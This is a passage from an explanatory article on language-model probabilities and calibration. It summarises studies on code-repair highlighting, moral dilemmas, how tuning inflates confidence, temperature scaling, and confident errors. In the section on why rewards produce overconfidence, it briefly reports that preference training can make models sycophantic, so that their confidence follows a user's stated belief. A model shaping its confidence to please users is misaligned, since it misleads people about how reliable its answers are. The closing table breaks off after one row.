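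Thirty programmers each repaired three short Python programs. One program had no highlights, another had every token with a probability below 0.694 highlighted, and the third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when repairing the same code. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters, 205 and 203 across the three programs.

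| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no measurable benefit. Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. They changed about one in four of the low-probability tokens when these were highlighted, only slightly more than the one in five they changed without highlights.

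Many low-probability tokens in the code were at points where a programmer has a free choice, such as the name of a new variable or the start of a function, loop or return statement. Comparison signs and words such as "not" and "and" can matter a great deal, and they also had low probabilities, but they were often correct. Several real faults had high probabilities. The model wrote the function name `is_ugly` where the task required `isUgly`, used a keyword that doesn't exist in Python, and added an unwanted "0" to a result. Low probability did identify one real fault, where the model used a function as if it changed a variable in place.

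The comparison favours the likely-edit highlights because they were based on edits by people who had already repaired the same three programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat them as a proof of concept, and a tool for new code would do less well. The threshold for the probability highlights was also high. A token at 0.69 is still more likely than all its alternatives together, so these highlights marked many mild uncertainties along with the severe ones. A lower threshold might have picked out errors better, but it would still have missed errors that the model wrote with high probability.

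### Moral choices and other questions with no agreed answer

Some decisions are hard because people disagree about the answer and no fact would settle it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models are less certain about such cases. Each scenario offers two actions. In 687 clear scenarios, a majority of human annotators judged one action preferable, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In 680 ambiguous scenarios, neither action was clearly better. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain wants to die, and the choice is whether to help her do so.

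The researchers put the scenarios to 28 models and estimated the probability of each action from sampled replies, grouping replies by the action they chose. This is a measure over meanings, like semantic entropy, so the choice of words does not affect it. They asked each question in six forms, made from three styles of question and two orders of the options, and averaged the results:

$$p(\text{action}) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} p(\text{action} \mid \text{form } z)$$

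Most models strongly favoured the preferred action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Between these two groups, uncertainty followed a human judgement of difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios and also found much greater uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. In those scenarios, the models' choices changed more often when the researchers asked a different type of question about the same scenario.

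Seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, were exceptions, with an average split of about 80 to 20 in the ambiguous scenarios. Four of the most consistent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also tended to favour the same actions as one another. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models a leaning that carried over to dilemmas, but they did not test this by comparing the same model before and after such training. If they are right, a model can be confident about a dilemma simply because its developers trained it to respond in a certain way.

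The six forms also show whether a model's choice depends on how the question is asked. If a model always chooses whichever action comes first, its probability is 1 in every prompt, but averaging over both orders gives 0.5 for each action. Some of the smaller models were uncertain in clear scenarios largely because their choices depended on the order of the options or the style of the question. A top-1 probability from one prompt would have hidden this instability, so a developer has to ask the question in more than one way to detect it.

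Calibration compares scores with the share of right answers, so it has no meaning for these choices unless someone decides what counts as right. Without that decision, a model that gives each action a probability of 0.5 in the case of the dying mother is neither overconfident nor underconfident. Researchers could compare its probabilities with the share of people who would choose each action, but this would measure agreement with public opinion rather than the quality of the model's advice.

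A low probability can still be useful here if it reflects the action and not just the wording. It then shows that the model has no settled preference in that context and that another sample could easily recommend the opposite. A user who receives a single firm recommendation can't see this. A developer could have the model present both options or leave the choice to a person. The probability can't show which action is better, and a model can give a high probability to a bad choice. Even in the clear scenarios, at least 7 of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game to win a free throw.

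## What does instruction tuning do to the probabilities?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published a comparison of the model's probabilities before and after tuning. It plotted the probability GPT-4 gave to each lettered option, on part of the MMLU exam, against how often options with that probability were right. The base model's probabilities nearly matched the frequencies, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After tuning, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

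Instruction tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people prefer, often with the help of a reward model trained to predict their judgements. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI's plots covered only the start and end of this process, so they could not show which stage made calibration worse. They also did not show whether the tuned probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

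### Calibration before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. They gave MMLU questions to base and tuned versions of six open-weight models and recorded the probabilities of the option letters. Each tuned model answered once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format.

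| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
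| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added only another 2.7. The choice of model mattered much more than the format. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B roughly doubled, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose almost sevenfold. Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated after tuning, but this is partly because it was more accurate. A model that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average.

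Models can be more overconfident on harder questions, where their accuracy is lower. On MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of the test, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions. Tuning raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 27.9% to 29.8% and its ECE from 0.02 to 0.64. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 0.94.

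Tuning can improve one property that researchers call calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of the text a model generates with the model's average loss on text written by people. Tuning reduced the mismatch in most of the model families tested, though it seemed to increase it in Llama 3. This measure concerns how varied the generated text is, so a model can improve on it while becoming more overconfident about its answers.

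### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects judgements that a model makes after answering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question and a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested all four options, so the models often judged answers they would not have chosen. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points when the model chose from seven labels between "very low" and "very high".

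The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, P(True) was 7.6 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Since only one of the four options can be right, a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

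A developer can therefore get a less inflated score by moving the answer into the user's turn before asking about it. This lowered the ECE of P(True) by 9.8 points on average. But lowering all of an overconfident model's scores tends to reduce its ECE, even if the scores get no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Moving the answer also doesn't change the top-1 probability at the answer token, which the model computes before it is asked to judge the answer.

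### Does tuning destroy the ranking or only the scale?

Because rescaling can correct inflated scores but not a poor ranking, it matters a great deal whether the ranking survives tuning.

Plaut and colleagues tested this on 14 chat models with five multiple-choice datasets and two wordings of the prompt, almost 600,000 prompts in all. The top-1 probability was consistently overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 models. But discrimination improved with accuracy (correlation 0.83). The average AUROC rose from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. The top-1 probability beat chance by a statistically significant margin in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four.

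The trend has exceptions. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69.0% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.62, while Llama 3 8B reached 0.71 with an accuracy of 58.6%. AUROC also varied by dataset. It averaged 0.58 on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which person a sentence refers to, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other four datasets. The models were about as accurate on WinoGrande as elsewhere, but their right answers were harder to tell from their wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues suspect that this is because the questions are designed to mislead. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.78 on them.

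The top-1 probability ranked answers better than the largest raw score did for 10 of the 12 open-weight models. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.82 with the top-1 probability and 0.73 with the largest raw score. This suggests that the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, added more noise than information on these tasks.

Plaut and colleagues then used the ranking to decide when a model should abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2, and they scaled the total so that a perfect score was 100. They chose each model's threshold using 20 random labelled questions.

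| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score when always answering | Score with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.52 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.69 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.76 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.62 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.86 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Falcon's improvement means little, because a model with a negative score can reach 0 by never answering. The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral is more informative. Mixtral was slightly more accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost three times as much from abstaining because its probabilities ranked its answers better. The gain also depends on the penalty for errors. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, abstaining left Llama 3 70B's score unchanged and raised GPT-4 Turbo's by only 0.3. Twenty labelled questions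 worked almost as well as half the dataset, but ten worked much worse.

These experiments show that the ranking remains useful after tuning in capable models. Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show how much tuning weakened the ranking. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested newer tuned models and found a similar pattern. On four classification tasks, they took the probability of the chosen label and divided it by the total for all permitted labels. The averages over these tasks were:

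| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 86.3% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4 9B | 84.9% | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.6% | 0.74 | 0.25 |

A tuned model can be well calibrated on such tasks, as GLM-4 was. The other four were clearly overconfident but still ranked their answers fairly well.

Dividing a label's probability by the total for all permitted labels made a large difference for some models. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the plain label probability of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. After the division it was 0.79. For GLM-4 the two versions were almost the same. This is probably because some models give part of their probability to tokens that aren't labels, in amounts unrelated to how hard the question is. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.60, "No" 0.02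 and other ways of starting a reply 0.38. The plain probability would look like doubt, but "Yes" has 97% of the probability that went to the two labels. A developer who looked only at the plain probability might conclude that tuning had destroyed the ranking when it had only changed how replies begin.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) is more pessimistic. It tested five model families on four multiple-choice datasets and found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single option, whatever the question. Their scores therefore hardly varied and helped little in judging individual answers. Mistral models were an exception. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the AUROC results, because scores of 0.9999 for right answers and 0.99 for wrong ones can separate the two as well as 0.9 and 0.5 can. But a user who set a threshold of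 0.9 would also accept the wrong answers scored at 0.99.

Xie and colleagues saw such crowding when they had Qwen3 4B answer trivia questions, judge each answer with a single "Yes" or "No" token, and look up documents whenever the probability of "Yes" was below a threshold. Hardly any scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so raising the threshold from one to the other increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. This gave the developer almost no control over the number of lookups. The ranking was still useful, since looking up only the lowest-scoring 25% gave roughly half the accuracy gain of looking up everything.

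### Rescaling with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct inflated probabilities. The developer collects some questions with known answers, tries different softmax temperatures, and keeps the one that minimizes the average cross-entropy loss on the correct options. The developer then uses that temperature for all new questions.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on models they had tuned with human preferences to be helpful and harmless. The tuned models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Dividing the earlier scores of 3, 2 and 0 by 2.5 gives 1.2, 0.8 and 0, which changes the probabilities from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15.

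The correction also spreads out probabilities crowded near 1. With two options, 0.9999 becomes 0.98 at a temperature of 2.5, while 0.99 becomes 0.86. A developer without the raw scores can divide the log-probabilities by the temperature and renormalise, provided the interface returns every option. This works because log-probabilities differ from raw scores only by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

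With two options, a single temperature leaves the order of the questions exactly as it was. If $d$ is the gap between the two raw scores, the top-1 probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

This always increases with $d$, so the question with the larger gap has the higher probability at every temperature, and the AUROC doesn't change.

With more than two options, a change in temperature can change the order of questions ranked by top-1 probability. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. On another question, it gives two options 0.60 and 0.40 and the other two almost nothing. At a temperature of 2.5, the first question's top probability falls to 0.42, because the three other options all gain probability, while the second question's falls only to 0.54. Such reversals affect questions whose remaining probability is spread differently,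 so the AUROC usually changes a little.

A single temperature also can't fix errors that run in opposite directions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on competition-level problems. They measured confidence as agreement among samples, but the difficulty is the same for token probabilities. Lowering all confidence would help with the harder problems but worsen the underconfidence on the easier ones. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't undo.

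### Why rewards produce overconfidence

Reward training gives a model no reason to keep its probabilities honest. Take a large group of two-option questions that the model can't tell apart, on which option A is right 60% of the time. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose that training instead rewards each right answer with 1 and each wrong answer with 0. If the model picks A with probability $p$, the average reward is

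$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

The expected reward is highest at $p=1$, so the model should always answer A. Its top-1 probability will then be 1, although it is right only 60% of the time. The reward trains the model to choose well but doesn't require it to keep a probability of 0.6 on A. The same applies to reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program supplies the reward.

In practice, developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. If they subtract a penalty of strength $\beta$ for the divergence between the old and new distributions, the best new probabilities are

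$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$. In the example, with old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, option A rises to about 0.92. With a weaker penalty, it gets closer to 1.

The formula also suggests that temperature scaling should work when training widens every gap between answers by roughly the same factor. Training adds $r(y)/\beta$ to each log-probability, which widens the gaps, and dividing the log-probabilities by that shared factor restores the original probabilities. No single temperature can reverse the change if training widens the gaps much more on some questions than on others.

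Another problem with preference training is that people do not reward correctness alone. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model comes to ignore alternatives that are less preferred but may be correct. The effect then carries over to questions with one right answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, has a similar effect in theory. Xie and colleagues point out that its loss depends on how much the preferred answer gains in probability relative to the rejected one, not on the absolute probability of either.

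Reward models can also favour confident language. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses and had reward models compare them. The reward models consistently preferred a response with a high score (7 to 10 out of 10) to the same response with a low score (0 to 3), even when people had rejected that response. Models also stated high confidence more often after preference tuning than before it. These results are good evidence about verbal confidence but weaker evidence about token probabilities, since a model could learn to write "Confidence: 9" without changing the probability of its answer.

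Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that preference training can also make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence follows what the user believes. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", a high probability on "Sydney" may partly reflect that remark. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues consider sycophancy an unlikely explanation for their own results, because their models were less confident in the user's answers than in their own. But the user's turn in their prompts gave a question and an answer without expressing any belief in the answer, so both effects could occur in the same model.

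Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think a broader cause is what developers choose to measure. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and few report calibration. A developer who compares two versions of a model on such benchmarks will keep the more accurate one, even if its probabilities are much less well calibrated.

### Does supervised tuning do damage too?

If the loss fully explained the miscalibration, supervised fine-tuning should not cause it, because it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this, again using agreement among samples, by comparing the base Mistral 7B model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and another that had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches their theory's prediction, but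 the evidence comes from a single family of models.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that supervised tuning alone can considerably worsen calibration. They tuned three base models on collections of example answers, mostly in widely used languages, without any preference training. They then measured calibration on versions of MMLU in 42 languages, using the probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the ECEs for two of the collections, OpenHermes and Tulu 3, with and without label smoothing, a change to the training targets.

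| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 2 2B rose sixfold after instruction tuning on OpenHermes. In Yoruba, which neither tuning dataset contained, tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy. On a harder test in 29 languages, the ECE also rose for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral's fell from 0.150 to about 0.13.

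The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison used only Mistral 7B, the model that supervised tuning harmed least in the multilingual study. Mistral models were also the exception to the crowding of probabilities on one option. A result from Mistral alone can therefore make supervised tuning look safer than it is for other models.

The theory is also compatible with both results. Minimising cross-entropy encourages calibration on data like the training data, but a few hundred thousand example conversations, mainly in English, barely constrain how a model spreads its probability over exam options in Yoruba. Drawing on earlier research, Huang, Lu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less diverse, which can harm calibration on unfamiliar inputs, though they did not test this directly.

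Xie and colleagues' experiments support the view that the match between training and test data matters. They trained three copies of the tuned Qwen3 4B on the same data, taken from the seven tasks they later used for testing. The averages include three tasks on which the score was the model's "Yes" or "No" judgement of its answer.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.81 | 0.163 |
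| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.88 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.81 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.79 | 0.117 |

Supervised training greatly improved calibration here but harmed it in the multilingual study, where the test questions looked very different from the training data. The paper also says that reinforcement learning and DPO made the scores less reliable, but both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so most of the harm may have happened before the experiment. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement with reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered the ECE by 2.8.

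### Repairs that change the model

These results suggest adding a final round of supervised training after the reward stage. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct answers as the examples. Training on the solutions supplied with the grade-school problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct answers raised it to 94.6%. The retrained model also let the developer control the share of questions it looked up, from 1.6% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.5% at 0.9. It reached 95% of the possible gain by looking up 58% of the questions. It is uncertain whether the improvement carries over to tasks that were not in the training data.

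Label smoothing reduces the harm supervised tuning does to calibration. The training target normally gives the next token in the example a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, 0.1 in Huang, Lu and colleagues' experiments, and spreads it evenly over all tokens, so pushing a probability all the way to 1 no longer lowers the training loss. In every row of the multilingual table, smoothing brought the ECE back close to the base model's or below it. Accuracy hardly changed, and the method required no training data in the less common languages.

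For reward training, the obvious repair is to include calibration in the reward. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this for stated confidence. One retrains the reward model on pairs of identical responses, so that it prefers high confidence after a good response and low confidence after a bad one. The other adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

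Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores 1 below, the same statement subtracts 0.8. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, the retrained reward model lowered the ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7. These gains concern the confidence the model states, so a developer who relies on token probabilities would have to check the probabilities separately.

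Reinforcement learning can improve calibration even when the reward comes from the model's own token probabilities. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), a model generates several solutions to a problem and learns, without labeled answers, to prefer those in which its chosen tokens have a clear lead over the alternatives. This improved calibration without lowering accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests, and models that started out poorly calibrated also became more accurate. The method depends on high-confidence solutions being right more often than low-confidence ones, so it could reinforce mistakes on questions about popular misconceptions.

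Other repairs use the base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* proposes merging the weights of the base and tuned models, which gives a better balance of accuracy and calibration than tuning alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that uses the base model's probabilities to correct the tuned model's, so it needs no labelled answers. Both methods require access to the base model, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

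## How many errors are made with high probability?

Even good calibration leaves some confident errors, the wrong answers whose decisive tokens had high probability. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A developer sets a threshold on the top-1 probability and shows users only the answers that pass it:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 700 | 50 | 6.7% |
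| Withheld | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Among the answers that users see, the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. But 50 of the 200 errors, a quarter, pass unflagged, and checking the withheld answers won't find them. The same threshold can therefore look useful or dangerous, depending on which figure a paper reports. Research on confident errors mostly reports the share of errors that pass, which means little to a user who doesn't know the total number of errors.

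Even a perfectly calibrated model can make a large share of its errors with high probability. Suppose it gives 900 answers a probability of 0.95 and another 100 a probability of 0.5. It will make about 45 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so nearly half its errors will be among the answers given 0.95. Some confident errors are therefore unavoidable, but it remains uncertain what causes them and whether any other signal would detect them.

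### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may give a wrong answer a high probability because it learned the wrong fact. To exclude such cases, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) studied only questions that a model could answer. For each question, the model saw three solved examples, then gave one greedy answer and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The study kept the questions that the model consistently got right.

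They then asked the same questions with a different introduction before them. In one version, a child asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the other, Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes such as "guss". If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as an error made despite knowledge.

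They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer (after skipping words such as "The" and "answer"), the margin at that token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that misclassified the fewest answers, counting both wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the threshold. With the child's prompt and questions from TriviaQA, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

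In the same test, the base Mistral model gave 18,916 right answers and made 691 errors. Confident errors were about 0.7% of all its answers.

Some of these errors may have been correct answers. Simhi and colleagues filtered out synonyms and near matches, which cut the number of apparent errors by 10 to 45%, but doubtful cases remained. Of the six examples they print, one is a clear mistake, in which the tuned Mistral model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99. Two others look right. A Gemma model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, where the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 series, while the reference answer came from the 1960s original. Right answers that a grader marks wrong will often have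 high probabilities, so grading mistakes probably inflate the share of confident errors.

However, the confident errors were partly consistent across prompts. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the confident errors that occurred with either prompt occurred with both, compared with 14% for the least confident errors and 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. In the base model, the overlap was 28% for the most confident errors and 23% for the least confident, so the confident errors were much less distinctive.

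*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests, including one with an instruction to rely on verifiable facts and not to speculate. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were on the confident side of the best threshold. Asking for accuracy did not prevent errors. After an instruction to be truthful and accurate, a Llama model wrongly changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

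The researchers also checked that their knowledge test measured something real by shifting each model's activations in the direction that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer, but only 5 to 7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the difference in correction rates supports distinguishing them.

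The figure of 9 to 43% is a share of the errors made despite knowledge, not of all errors. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts and 31% in none. With the ordinary prompts, it wrongly answered about 5% of the questions it knew, or about 3.4% of all the questions, so errors made despite knowledge were about a tenth of its errors. Neither paper measured how confident the models were when they made other errors, so the share of all errors made with high confidence could be higher or lower than 9 to 43%.

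*HACK* also helps to interpret the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 in Mistral. Simhi and colleagues fitted a separate threshold to each model. On TriviaQA, 18% of these errors were above the threshold for the base model and 22% for the tuned one. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, the share fell from 40% to 29%. Tuning raised the probabilities of the errors but did not consistently make them harder to separate from right answers, which fits the earlier evidence that tuning harms calibration more than ranking. But a developer who kept the base model's threshold of 0.5 would miss many more errors after tuning.

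### When the right answer also has high probability

A model can also give a wrong answer while much of its probability is on the right one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, using a question whose answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Each of these tokens could begin an accepted name for the building, and with a few rarer ones they added up to 0.50. But greedy decoding picked "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, because it was the most likely single token, at 0.312.

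To find such cases, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)$$

Here $S$ is the set of those tokens. The paper calls a wrong answer a commitment failure if the total was at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% of the errors in the smallest tuned models, 41% in Qwen2.5 72B and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. The paper concludes that larger models more often fail on questions whose answers they know.

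This measure can greatly overstate the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token matched an accepted answer, and the mistake came later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Smith, even if the model would name Levine every time. The same can happen with "The", which was sometimes the most likely first token in the smaller Qwen models. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that starts with the same token. Cases where the first token was itself wrong are better evidence, but they made up only 3 to 10% of all errors.

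In these clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In tuned Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In the base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the smaller ones, so size is not the only difference between them. Comparing tuned and base versions of the same model gives better evidence, and it suggests that tuning makes the wrong token more probable.

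Few of the errors in large tuned models occur because the right answer's probability is split between spellings. In these models, one token usually had nearly all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token had more. Adding up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer before choosing one corrected only about 2% of the clearer cases in the two largest tuned models, compared with 6 to 7% in their base versions, where the probability was more widely split.

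In a commitment failure, the right answer by definition has a probability of at least 0.2, so a wrong first token can have at most 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 at that token would flag all the clearer cases, including those from the 72-billion-parameter model. Commitment failures help to explain errors made with moderate probability, but not an answer such as "J.K. Rowling" at 0.99.

The probability of the generated answer still helped distinguish right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 across the nine tuned models. $P_{\text{mass}}$ did better, at 0.82 to 0.94, but it requires a list of accepted answers, which a developer could use to mark the answers directly.

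### Errors inherited from the context

A next-token probability depends on all the text before it, including any mistakes. Suppose a model is computing 17 × 6 + 50 and writes that 17 × 6 is 112 instead of 102, with a probability of 0.35 on the wrong digit. It then adds 50 and writes the wrong answer, 162, with a probability of 0.99.

The 0.99 is reasonable for the sum, since 112 + 50 is 162, but it is not the probability that 162 correctly answers the original question. Before the model wrote the wrong digit, its chance of reaching 162 by this route was about 0.35 × 0.99, or 0.35. A developer who reads only the final answer's probability will see a confident error, but may notice where it began by also reading the earlier probabilities.

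The same pattern occurs in prose. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) used model responses in which each unsupported token is labelled. The first token of an unsupported passage had higher entropy than the tokens after it and was much easier to detect.

A model can be nearly certain of a token in a name and still get the whole name wrong. In one of Yeom and colleagues' examples, the right answer is George Washington and the model answers George Washington Carver. In cases like this, where the first two tokens matched an accepted answer, tuned models with at least 70 billion parameters had an average entropy of only 0.05 to 0.10 at the second token. "Washington" is very likely to follow "George", but its high probability doesn't indicate which of the two men the model will name.

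The original mistake may come from a user, a search result or another program instead of the model, in which case the model's output may contain no uncertain token. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this case with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong value and let the model continue. Some values were off by one or ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage.

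They then computed six scores from the tokens the model wrote next. Three were based on entropy, and the others were the lowest top-1 probability, the average margin and the average negative log-probability. They also trained a probe on the model's activations to detect whether the context contained a planted error. The table gives AUROCs for the best of the six scores and for the probe.

| Model | Best probability score, detecting the error | Probe, detecting the error | Probe, predicting a wrong final answer |
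|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
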